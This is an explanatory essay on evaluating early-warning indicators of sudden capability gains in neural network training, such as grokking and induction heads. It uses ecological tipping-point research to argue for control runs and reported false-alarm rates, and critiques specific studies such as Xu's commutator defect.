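# Testing warnings of new AI capabilities: control runs, blinding and false-alarm rates

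## What a warning of a capability transition is, and how it can fail

In AI research, an early-warning indicator is a quantity that researchers measure while a model trains, expecting it to change before the model suddenly gains a new capability. Candidates include oscillations in the training error, the geometry of the network's internal activity, and the growth of one particular component. Developers want these indicators because they would like to know what a model will be able to do before it can do it. Ecologists have worked with the same idea for longer. They look for signs that a lake or a fish population is about to collapse, and they have learned how easily those signs mislead.

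### Training runs and two sudden changes

A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called weights. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how wrong the network's predictions are (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the full sequence of steps, from random starting weights to the end of the computing budget. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can therefore train the same small network thirty times, changing only the seed, to see how much of the outcome is luck, whereas they can't rerun the history of a natural system such as a lake.

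A transition is a rapid change during training from lacking a capability to having it. Two examples have become the usual test cases because they occur fairly reliably in small networks, which take little compute to train.

One capability transition is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock) and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reported grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the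 set-up slightly non-standard.

A sudden jump in test scores can follow gradual changes inside a network, which is a good reason to think some warning may be possible. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave an example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They analysed a one-layer network that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it computed the sums using sines and cosines at five main frequencies. They then went back through training and measured the loss with those frequencies removed, and again with only those frequencies left in. Both measures changed smoothly well before accuracy on unseen sums did. The network had first memorised its examples, then slowly built the general method while its test scores stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay (a standard pressure towards small weights) removed the memorised answers.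 Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to measure because they had already analysed the finished network, so these particular measures are better suited to explaining a transition than to forecasting one.

The other test case comes from language models. Their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced the mechanism to a pair of heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the token after it. The second uses that information to find what came after the previous A. The mechanism needs two layers, so ordinary one-layer models never form it.

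In deeper models, induction heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the reduction in prediction error from having more preceding text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats.

The first head of the pair is a natural indicator for the second. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and in all 30 runs the first head crossed its alarm level beforehand.

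### Slowing down before a tipping point

Many ecosystems can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the example of a shallow lake, which can be clear and full of water plants or cloudy and full of algae. As nutrients slowly build up, a clear lake may change very little until it reaches a tipping point, where the clear state becomes unstable and the lake shifts to the cloudy one.

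Theory predicts that a lake close to this point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect that goes by the name of critical slowing down. Write x for the lake's distance from its resting state. Near that state, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = λx, with λ negative,

so a disturbance dies away over a time of about 1/|λ|. At the tipping point λ reaches zero and the recovery time becomes infinite. If λ moves from −0.5 to −0.05 per day, the recovery time goes from 2 days to 20.

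Observers can see this without disturbing the lake themselves, because weather and chance disturb it all the time. With daily readings, each value is a fraction α of the previous one plus fresh noise, where α = e^λ. This fraction is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. In the example, α rises from 0.61 to 0.95. When the lake recovers slowly, much of yesterday's disturbance remains when today's arrives, so the disturbances accumulate and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, increases. The variance equals the variance of the daily noise divided by 1 − α², so it rises from 1.6 to 10.5 times the noise variance.

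In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) describe the usual way to look for this in data. The analyst subtracts any slow trend, computes the variance or autocorrelation within a window half as long as the record, and repeats the calculation as the window slides forward. The analyst then checks whether the resulting values rise over time.

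The usual measure of a rise is Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of values in the series:

τ = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) ÷ (all pairs).

In the series 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5, 1.6, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. τ is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls.

High values of τ can easily arise by chance, because neighbouring windows share most of their data and a random drift can resemble a trend. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated a harvested population under constant conditions and still got a wide range of τ values, both positive and negative. A τ high enough to exceed 90% of chance results when the window was 5% of the record exceeded only 60% when the window was half the record. Some researchers nevertheless treat any positive τ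 as a warning, as in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*. When there is no real trend, τ is about as likely to be positive as negative, so that rule should raise a false alarm roughly half the time.

In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) shows that plain noise of slowly growing strength, with no tipping point, gave an average τ of 0.873. This was higher than the averages for all seven simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point, which ranged from 0.680 to 0.839.

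Better statistics would not fix all of this, because slowing down and sudden change can each occur without the other. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation twice. With strong feedback the circulation collapsed at a tipping point, and with weak feedback it declined smoothly and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both cases. Sudden change can also come without these signals. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a simulated food chain in which slightly stronger environmental noise wipes out the top predator, but the variance of the populations does not change as the noise approaches that level. A single large shock can also cause a sudden change with no slowing down beforehand.

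The theory fits neural networks even less well. It assumes that a system stays near a stable state while outside conditions change slowly, but a network in mid-training may not be near one, since training keeps changing its weights. Many of the indicators that researchers propose for grokking don't depend on slowing down, so they have to be judged by counting how often they are right.

### Counting hits and false alarms

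*ILDR* (2026), a study of grokking, uses a simple rule for counting warnings. It records a geometric measure of the network at step 3,000 as a baseline, and the alarm is the first step at which the measure exceeds 2.5 times that baseline. The run counts as having the capability at the first check where accuracy on unseen examples passes 95%, and this is called the event. The lead time is the number of steps from alarm to event, so an alarm at step 6,000 and an event at step 9,000 give a lead of 3,000 steps.

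Any run can then end in one of four ways. A run is a hit if the alarm comes before the event, and a miss if the event occurs with no earlier alarm, even if one comes later. A control run is a comparable run in which the capability does not appear. An alarm in a control run is a false alarm, and no alarm is a correct silence. Some runs are hard to classify. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that nobody can train a model forever, so a run that has not grokked might only have stopped too soon. Such a run is censored, so calling it a control run is a guess.

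Suppose a laboratory trains 20 small networks, of which 8 reach the event and 12 are control runs. The table gives invented results for one indicator at five alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So high that no run reaches it | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 × baseline | 3 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 38% | 8% |
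| 3 × baseline | 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 × baseline | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Zero | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate is the share of runs with an event in which the alarm fired before the event. At three times baseline, that is 6 of 8, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of control runs in which the alarm fired, here 3 of 12, or 25%. The detection rate is calculated only from runs with an event, so it doesn't measure how often the alarm fires in control runs.

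The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. In this example, it starts at the bottom left, where the alarm never fires, climbs steeply through (8%, 38%) and (25%, 75%), then flattens through (75%, 100%) to the top right corner. A good indicator's curve passes close to the top left corner. An indicator unrelated to the event follows the diagonal on average, so a threshold that catches a quarter of the events, for example, also raises false alarms in a quarter of the control runs. Which point on the curve to use depends on how harmful missed events and false alarms are.

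The bottom row of the table is an alarm that always fires. It is worthless because it fires whether or not a transition is coming. Yet it catches every event, and because it fires at the first step, it has the longest possible lead time, so it beats every serious indicator when judged on detection and lead time alone.

Real indicators can come close to this. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested an indicator on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The indicator measures how badly a simple linear model reproduces recent changes in the network's outputs. The main rule required it to exceed ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. This rule caught 4 of the 5 transitions, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also fired in 6 of the 12 other runs. Lowering the threshold to five times baseline caught all 5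 transitions, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but produced false alarms in 11 of the 12 other runs. Raising it to twenty times baseline cut the false alarms to 3 but caught only 2 transitions.

The same study reports an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is higher than the counts allow, since no curve through those three points could enclose an area above 0.80. The two differ because the 0.93 measures how well the indicator's scores rank whole runs, with grokking runs above non-grokking ones, whereas a hit in the counts also requires the alarm to come before the event. An indicator that is good at identifying which runs grok can therefore still be mediocre at warning of it in advance.

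Early-warning signals have also performed poorly in ecology. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) fitted two models to each of three records, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing collapse, then simulated 500 series from each model. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, rising variance detected 25% of the approaching collapses for a simulated population, 5.0% for a laboratory population of water fleas, and 5.4% for an ice-core record of past climate. A random alarm with the same false-alarm rate would detect 5%.

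Even a striking plot of some quantity climbing just before a network groks is weak evidence that the quantity can predict grokking. Before trusting an indicator, researchers need at least its false-alarm rate, which they can measure only on runs without a transition. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* argues that ecologists had largely overlooked this rate because they tested their warning signals mainly on systems they already knew to be heading for a transition.

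## Why testing only on runs that changed exaggerates success

Testing an indicator only on lakes that collapsed, or only on networks that gained a capability, leaves its false-alarm rate unknown. Selecting cases this way can also distort the indicator's values, making it look better than it would in a fair sample of the same systems. Collecting more cases of the same kind solves neither problem.

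If analysts tested a warning sign only on stock market crashes, they would miss its false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that the variability of prices rose before every known crash, a detection rate of 100%. The study also looked at lesser-known periods of rising prices and found seven false alarms, in which variability rose strongly but no crash followed.

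*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of system that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transitions. Their false-alarm rate is 100%, and testing only on lakes that collapsed would not reveal it, however many lakes were tested.

### Why a chance collapse can look like a warning

The distortion arises because systems sometimes collapse by chance, with no tipping point approaching. The ecologist Carl Boettiger began to worry about this when considering the ancient climate shifts that researchers had used to test warning signals. He recalls in *prosecutors fallacy* (2012), an entry in his online lab notebook, that a search through historical records might pick out chance shifts, and that this selection might make them resemble shifts with a real warning.

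Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested this suspicion by simulation in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. The title refers to a mistake in a Californian trial, where a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. In a city of millions, more than one person might match, so the chance that a matching person is innocent can be substantial even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to match.

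The same is true of population collapses. A stable population may be very unlikely to die out by chance in any one century, but a researcher who searches long records for sudden collapses is selecting for those rare cases, and usually cannot tell them from collapses with a cause.

The simulated population follows two rules, where n is the number of animals:

births per unit of time = 500n² ÷ (n² + 200²)

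deaths per unit of time = 0.5n + 180

Births and deaths balance at about 504 animals, and a population near that size tends to return to it. They also balance at about 250, but that balance is unstable. Below 250, births no longer replace deaths and the population declines toward extinction.

A steadily rising death rate would push this population to a tipping point, but Boettiger and Hastings kept the death rate and everything else constant. No tipping point was approaching, so an early-warning indicator should not have signalled one. Only an unlucky run of births and deaths could bring the population below 250.

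They ran each simulation for 50,000 units of time and recorded the population every 50, which makes 1,000 readings. The population collapsed in 266 simulations. The preprint gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger number fits better, because the paper puts chance collapses at about 1% of simulations, and 266 is 1.3% of 20,000 but 27% of 1,000.

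For each collapse, Boettiger and Hastings kept the 500 readings leading up to it and ended the record while the population was still above the threshold, much as an ecologist would to exclude the collapse itself. They measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation with the usual sliding window and Kendall's tau. They then compared the tau values with those from records of the same length in a random sample of all the simulations.

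For both indicators, the τ values of the collapsed populations tended to be positive, and many were significantly larger than those of otherwise identical populations that had survived. The values also tended to be positive in a different population model, in which both stable states have living animals. In these simulations, every positive τ would have been a false alarm if taken as a warning of a tipping point.

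An invented example shows where the trend comes from. Suppose six successive readings of a population differ from 504 animals by +20, −30, +10, −20, +30 and −10. Their variance is 467 and their lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.71. The next three readings are 60, 120 and 180 below 504, which leaves the population at 324 animals, still above the threshold. Over the latest six readings, the variance is 5,033 and the autocorrelation is 0.51. Both indicators have risen sharply, even though the rules for births and deaths haven't changed.

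Most populations that wander this far come back. But a population has to wander this far before it can collapse, so every record that ends in a collapse ends with at least the start of such a move, while few other records end that way.

The size of the bias depends on how often someone takes a reading. If the whole excursion happens between two readings, it goes unrecorded and causes no bias. The bias is largest when the excursion fills much of the sliding window.

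Boettiger and Hastings agree that ending the record earlier, at the last moment when the population was at its resting level, would remove the bias in a simulation, where that level is known exactly. In a real lake, nobody knows the resting level exactly, and it moves if a tipping point is approaching. Ending the record earlier would also discard part of any real signal. A forecaster watching a lake in real time can't use this remedy, because there is no collapse to cut back from.

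Boettiger and Hastings also tried a stricter method on the same 266 collapses. It fits an equation for a system nearing a tipping point and estimates a number m, which should be negative if the system is approaching one and about zero if it is stable. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero. Boettiger's *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012) reports an early trial with the same result for 129 chance collapses among 1,000 simulations. The method seems less prone to false alarms because it tests for a specific pattern of lost stability, not just any rise, and a chance excursion doesn't match that pattern. Boettiger and Hastings warn that it is still not immune. An alarm that never fired would also pass this test, so the method needs a good detection rate as well.

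### Whether a chance collapse gives any real warning

In 2013 the ecologist J. M. Drake drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same simulations. According to Boettiger and Hastings, Drake argued that if variance and autocorrelation tend to rise before chance collapses, forecasters could use these increases to predict such collapses, which researchers had thought impossible.

An alarm that is more common before collapses than elsewhere does raise the probability of a collapse, but the increase can be small. If 1.3% of populations collapse, and the alarm is twice as common in records that end in collapse as in the rest, an alarm raises the chance of collapse only to about 2.6%.

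In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied that the same pattern comes before any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows. To show this, they selected simulations that made a large excursion, without requiring a collapse. In the population model, they chose runs where the population fell to 250. With the 2012 parameter values, that is almost exactly the extinction threshold, so this half of the demonstration does little to separate excursions from collapses.

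The other half is much more convincing. It uses a model with a single stable state, called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

dX = −αX dt + σ dB, with α = 5 and σ = 3.5.

X is again the distance from the resting state, the αX term pulls it back towards zero, and dB is random noise. The model has no second state, so a transition is impossible. X has a standard deviation of about 1.1 around zero. Boettiger and Hastings selected simulations in which X reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, and analysed the 1,500 readings before that point. The τ values for both variance and autocorrelation again clearly tended to be positive.

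The reply largely succeeds. Rising variance in these cases means that the system has moved far from its usual state, which a forecaster could see from the readings themselves. A population of 324 animals is in more danger than one of 504, but its dynamics still push it back towards 504, and it will probably return.

Any warning that remains is also short. According to the theory that Boettiger and Hastings cite, the average wait for an excursion of size L is proportional to exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the excursion itself is proportional to log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 4σ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the length of the excursion. A population might therefore be stable for a very long time and then collapse quickly, with the warning confined to a brief period at the end that is useful only if people can act within it.

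### What happens when quiet lakes are included

These indicators have performed much worse on real records that include systems that did not change abruptly. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) used plankton records from nine lakes with long monitoring programmes. Earlier publications had identified a regime shift, meaning an abrupt and lasting change, in only four of them. A study that started from published shifts would have left out the other five.

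O'Brien and colleagues checked the plant plankton and animal plankton in each lake separately for sudden breaks over time, matching breaks as temperature and nutrients changed, and densities that fell into two distinct clusters. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type met all the requirements for a critical transition: the animal plankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona, and the plant plankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington. Several other changes were abrupt but lacked the signs of a tipping point.

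The team cut the records at each transition, which left 44 series that were heading for a transition and 242 that were not. An alarm that fired on every series would score 100% if tested only on the 44, but 85% of its alarms would be false on the full set.

O'Brien and colleagues removed trends and seasonal patterns using the method that gave the most correct predictions in the transitioning lakes, to show the indicators at their best. Most indicators still did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. Researchers had previously tested such newer methods mainly on simulated systems, along with some real transitions that O'Brien and colleagues call "cherry-picked".

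Selection isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. The lake records covered only 9 to 30 years before any transition, with a median of 17, and few of the lakes went through the kind of change the theory describes. Either could make a sound indicator perform poorly. Even so, a manager who doesn't know which lake will change should expect results closer to these than to those from famous collapses.

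Experiments avoid much of this problem because the researcher sees every replicate and doesn't have to pick cases from a historical record. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated laboratory populations and whole-lake experiments for this reason. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also consider comparisons across replicate systems stronger evidence than observational records alone. Replicate runs of small neural networks take little compute, so researchers have little reason to leave out the runs in which nothing changed.

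### Does the same bias affect training runs?

The bias in the population model arises only when chance affects the results, and chance plays a large part in training. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied a network of about 12,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) over many seeds, and points out that researchers usually report grokking from single runs. A single run can't show how much of the result was due to chance.

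Results can vary widely between seeds. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained networks on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. At one learning rate (which sets how far the weights move at each step), three runs that differed only in their seed grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. At double that rate, two of the three runs grokked and the third did not within its training budget.

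Chance can produce a transition where a researcher expects none. Xu's companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), used 12 modular arithmetic runs without weight decay as controls. One of them grokked anyway, at step 41,700. Someone who collected only examples of grokking would keep that run and discard the other 11.

The more closely an indicator follows the quantity that defines the event, the more this distorts it. Suppose a researcher selects runs in which test accuracy passed 95%, ends each record just before that point, and calculates the variance of test accuracy. The window then includes the start of the climb, so the variance will tend to rise, which is the same artefact as in the population model.

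An indicator that comes from the network's weights or internal activity is less closely linked to test accuracy. Random fluctuations could still move both, but they don't have to. A network also differs from Boettiger and Hastings's population, in which nothing builds up before the collapse. Nanda and colleagues found that a network can build a general method well before its test accuracy improves. A warning of grokking can therefore be genuine even if the timing depends on the seed.

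Researchers could test this directly by saving a checkpoint when the alarm fires, continuing training from it many times with the examples in different random orders, and counting how often and how soon the capability appears. They could then do the same from checkpoints at the same step in runs where no alarm had fired. If the alarm predicts the capability, the capability should appear more often or sooner after an alarm. The test would also separate Drake's claim from Boettiger and Hastings's reply, because it measures the risk at the moment of the alarm, regardless of how the original run ended.

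In training, though, the missing false-alarm rate is probably the larger problem. Boettiger and Hastings's population was in a steady state, so a rising trend was unusual and appeared because of how runs were selected. A network changes throughout training, and many quantities rise in nearly every run, including runs that never gain the capability. A researcher can therefore find a rise before every transition even without selecting runs that changed by chance.

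### The commutator defect: lead times without false-alarm rates

Xu's two papers are a good place to see what the missing rate does to a claim. Their indicator, the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu updates the network on batch A and then batch B, starts again, and updates on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two results, adjusted for the size of the steps:

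defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ ÷ (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after training on the two batches in each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients (the directions in which each batch pushes the weights), and η is the step size. If each batch's gradient is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. The defect grows where the loss curves sharply, much as walking east then north on a globe can take you to a different place than walking north then east. Xu takes several measurements with different batches and uses the median.

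The rule raises an alarm when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The threshold of 20 guards against alarms caused by a baseline close to zero.

In the companion paper, Xu trained networks on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. The networks grokked on four of the operations. In all 12 of those runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking, with a mean of 1,117. Xu reports a sign test with p = 2⁻¹², about 0.0002. That is the chance of getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses, so the test rules out an alarm that was equally likely to come before or after grokking. But an alarm that fires early in every run, whether or not the network groks, would get the same p-value.

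The other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, provide six control runs. The networks never learned to generalise in these runs, but the defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, with a maximum of 47. All six controls therefore easily met the first condition of the alarm rule.

The paper gives these controls' growth relative to the baseline but not their absolute values, so we can't tell whether they met the second condition. A control with 47-fold growth would have exceeded 20 if its baseline was above 0.43, and one with 30-fold growth would have needed a baseline above 0.67. The false-alarm rate on these runs could be anything from 0 to 6 out of 6.

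Xu's interpretation suggests that at least some of the controls raised an alarm. The paper cites the controls as the reason for calling the onset of defect growth (the alarm) "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking. The four operations that normally grok also showed comparable growth when trained without weight decay, and they too failed to generalise. Xu concludes that the defect can detect a reorganisation in the network but can't predict whether grokking will follow. The evidence supports only this claim, which is much weaker than a claim of early warning.

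A higher threshold might work better. The defect grew at least 513-fold in every grokking run and at most 47-fold in the controls, so a threshold of 100 times baseline would have caused no false alarms in the six controls. But Xu notes that the two groups overlap early in training and separate only in hindsight. The paper does not give lead times for a higher threshold, so it is unclear how much warning would remain.

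The early-warning paper extends the work to SCAN and to Dyck, a task in which the network tracks how deeply brackets are nested. It reports "no false positives" from six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. By Xu's definition, an alarm that fired at the first step of every run would also have no false positives. The paper gives no alarm times for the controls, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

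The table collects the counts from both papers. The runs in different rows may overlap.

| Experiment | Runs that grokked | Alarm before grokking | Runs that did not grok | Alarms in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, main setting | 12 | 12 | 6 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic, six learning rates | 72 | 43 | 36 | Not reported |
| SCAN, five learning rates | 12 | 11 | 1 | Not reported |
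| Dyck, six learning rates | 15 | 14 or 15 | 1 | Not reported |
| SCAN and Dyck, with controls lacking weight decay | 6 | 6 | 6 | Not reported |

The headline results also leave out some misses. One SCAN network grokked at step 2,500 with no alarm, but the paper's summary reports 11 of 11 because it includes only runs with a detectable alarm. For Dyck, the text reports 14 runs with a warning, while the table of individual runs lists 15.

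The gap is much larger for arithmetic. Four operations, six learning rates and three seeds make 72 grokking runs, but the analysis of lead times uses only the 43 with a detectable alarm. Many of the other 29 were probably fast runs, because Xu explains that networks at the highest learning rates grok so quickly that the alarm and the event coincide. Even so, if grokking can happen without the alarm, the alarm as Xu defines it isn't strictly necessary for grokking either.

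Xu's evidence that the defect matters comes partly from interventions. Restricting the updates entirely to 16 directions chosen from an earlier run stopped grokking in all 12 arithmetic runs, but restricting them entirely to 16 random directions also stopped it. The choice of directions mattered only when the restriction was partial, which delayed grokking with the chosen directions but hardly at all with random ones. Pushing the weights in the direction of the defect did not change when grokking occurred in arithmetic, but on Dyck a single large push brought it forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. These experiments are evidence about what causes grokking, but a quantity can be part of the cause and still make a poor alarm if it also rises in runs that don't grok because another necessary condition is missing.

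Xu also draws attention to how the lead time grows. On SCAN, the slowest run grokked at step 115,000 and the alarm came at step 3,000, so 97% of the run was still to come. Across 11 runs the lead time followed the curve

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

with R² = 0.990, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu argues that the warning becomes proportionally longer in slower runs.

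An alarm that goes off at step 1,000 in every run, using no information about the network, does nearly as well. Applied to the same 11 grokking steps, it gives an exponent of 1.21 and R² = 0.985. In the slowest run, 99% of training would still lie ahead when it went off. It would also have caught the SCAN run that the defect missed and gone off before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs. The pattern appears because lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so if the alarm always comes early, lead time must grow with the length of the run.

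The fitted curve can't hold in general, because past about 39,000 steps it gives a lead time longer than the whole run, which would put the alarm before training began.

Individual Dyck runs also support this. At one learning rate, the alarm fired at step 200 for all three seeds, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm did not indicate which network would grok first.

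The defect may still be useful, but these lead times can't distinguish a useful indicator from one that merely tracks training time. Control runs could make that distinction. Xu nevertheless recommends monitoring the defect in practice, arguing that once it spikes, generalisation is likely to follow within a predictable window. This argument commits the prosecutor's fallacy. The runs show that an alarm is likely if a network groks, but the recommendation depends on how likely a network is to grok if there is an alarm.

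Another measure in the companion paper has better support, because Xu checked it in the controls. It is the gap in strength between the second and third most important directions in the last ten recorded weight changes. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of the 12 controls without weight decay, the one that eventually grokked.

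This is promising, but it hasn't yet been tested as an alarm. Xu measured how far the gap shrank from its highest value before grokking to its value at the grokking step, and nobody watching a live run knows when that step will come. A fixed threshold might solve this, since the average gap at grokking was below 1 for each operation and Xu reports that it stayed above 13 in the controls. But unlike the other runs, the controls had no weight decay, and that difference could affect the gap whether or not a network is about to grok.

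Getting the missing numbers would take little computing time. Xu has published the code for both papers and estimates that repeating all the experiments takes about 9 hours for arithmetic and 24 hours for SCAN and Dyck on a single Apple computer. The only new step would be to apply the existing alarm rule to the control runs.

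## Training control runs in which the capability does not appear

To measure a false-alarm rate, researchers usually have to produce control runs deliberately. Around 2010, ecologists began doing the equivalent with living systems, pushing some towards a major change and keeping comparable ones as they were.

### How ecologists built controls

*Data from: Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (Drake and Griffen, 2015), the data record for their 2010 study, describes an experiment on laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. Drake and Griffen kept some populations in constant conditions and gradually cut the food supply of the others until births could no longer keep up with deaths. Four indicators gave warning of extinction, in some cases 110 days (about eight generations) ahead. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns.

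The constant populations also served as a reference that made the warnings easier to interpret, because the declining populations had fluctuated early on, even before their food supply began to fall. Training runs have a similar settling-in period, when the loss drops steeply and many other quantities change quickly.

Whole lakes are much harder to replicate. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) used two Michigan lakes separated by an earthen dike. Peter Lake had many small plankton-eating fish and only about 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat such fish. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 more in 2009. The bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. The team added no fish to Paul Lake, which already had 200 to 330 adult bass.

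The team measured chlorophyll, a gauge of how much algae is in the water, every day in both lakes over three summers, using identical methods. Each day they calculated the indicators from the previous 28 days of measurements. For much of 2009 and early 2010, variance was far higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake, and Peter Lake's autocorrelation was close to 1 for weeks at a time. The two lakes had similar fish, plankton and chlorophyll by about August 2010, more than a year after the first warnings.

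The comparison with Paul Lake makes the weather an unlikely explanation, because both lakes had the same weather. Older records also rule out a permanent difference between the lakes, since in each year from 2005 to 2007, chlorophyll varied less relative to its average in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake.

But one lake without a false alarm is very little evidence about the false-alarm rate. Paul Lake was also already in the state that Peter Lake was heading for, so it could not have gone through the same change. And since nobody added fish to Paul Lake, the comparison can't fully separate the signs of an approaching shift from the effects of adding fish. A third lake, stocked with the same number of fish of a kind that would not transform it, would have helped. Small training runs need little enough compute that researchers can include that kind of control.

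### Ways to obtain a control run

The closest control is a run with the same settings that happens not to gain the capability. Ootani trained a small network on addition modulo 10 with 300 different seeds and a weight decay of 0.01. Only 74 runs grokked, which here means reaching 70% accuracy on unseen sums, and the other 226 could serve as controls. If an alarm fires in the 74 but not in the 226, the settings can't explain the difference, because all 300 runs share them. Some of the 226 probably came close to grokking, which makes the test more demanding.

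The number of runs needed depends on how often the capability appears. With a weight decay of 0.1, 86 of 100 seeds grokked, so a researcher who wanted 30 controls would need about 214 runs. That takes about four hours at Ootani's typical 67 seconds per run, but training a large model that many times would be infeasible. If every seed gains the capability, as in Howe's 30 induction-head networks, this method gives no controls.

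Tiny numerical differences can change which runs become controls. Ootani repeated the 300 runs using four processor threads instead of one, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. This reversed the outcome for 49 seeds, of which 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four. Seed 132 reached 25% accuracy in one version and 100% in the other.

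Such pairs would make excellent controls, since both runs start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. They are also a good reason to record the indicator and the outcome in the same run, because a control may grok if a researcher reruns it on another machine to measure something new.

Many published controls are censored runs, which ended before the capability appeared. They require no extra training, but an alarm in one of them could be correct, because the capability might have appeared soon after the run ended. Howe therefore keeps them separate from runs that cannot gain the capability.

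Wang and colleagues stopped all their runs at 6,000 steps. Runs grokked at step 3,398 on average with a weight decay of 1 and at step 1,528 with a weight decay of 2, which suggests that runs with even weaker decay might need more than 6,000 steps. The run in Xu's companion paper that grokked at step 41,700 would have counted as a control under the same limit.

Researchers should extend all the censored runs equally. Extending only the runs in which the alarm fired would favour the indicator, because false alarms could become hits but silent runs could not become misses. If researchers can't extend them all, they can report the false-alarm rate for a stated period, such as "no event within 6,000 steps", and give the rate for blocked runs separately.

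Switching off weight decay, as Xu did, is an easy way to make grokking less likely. If the alarm doesn't go off in these runs, that shows the indicator doesn't rise in every network trained on the task. But this doesn't reliably prevent grokking. In Ootani's experiments, 2 of 10 networks grokked without weight decay and 9 of 10 grokked at a strength of 0.1. None grokked at a strength of 1, where Xu's networks usually did.

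Ootani's networks at a strength of 1 would also make poor controls. Their best accuracy on unseen sums averaged 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so they had probably learned very little. Almost any indicator of learning would give no warning in such a run.

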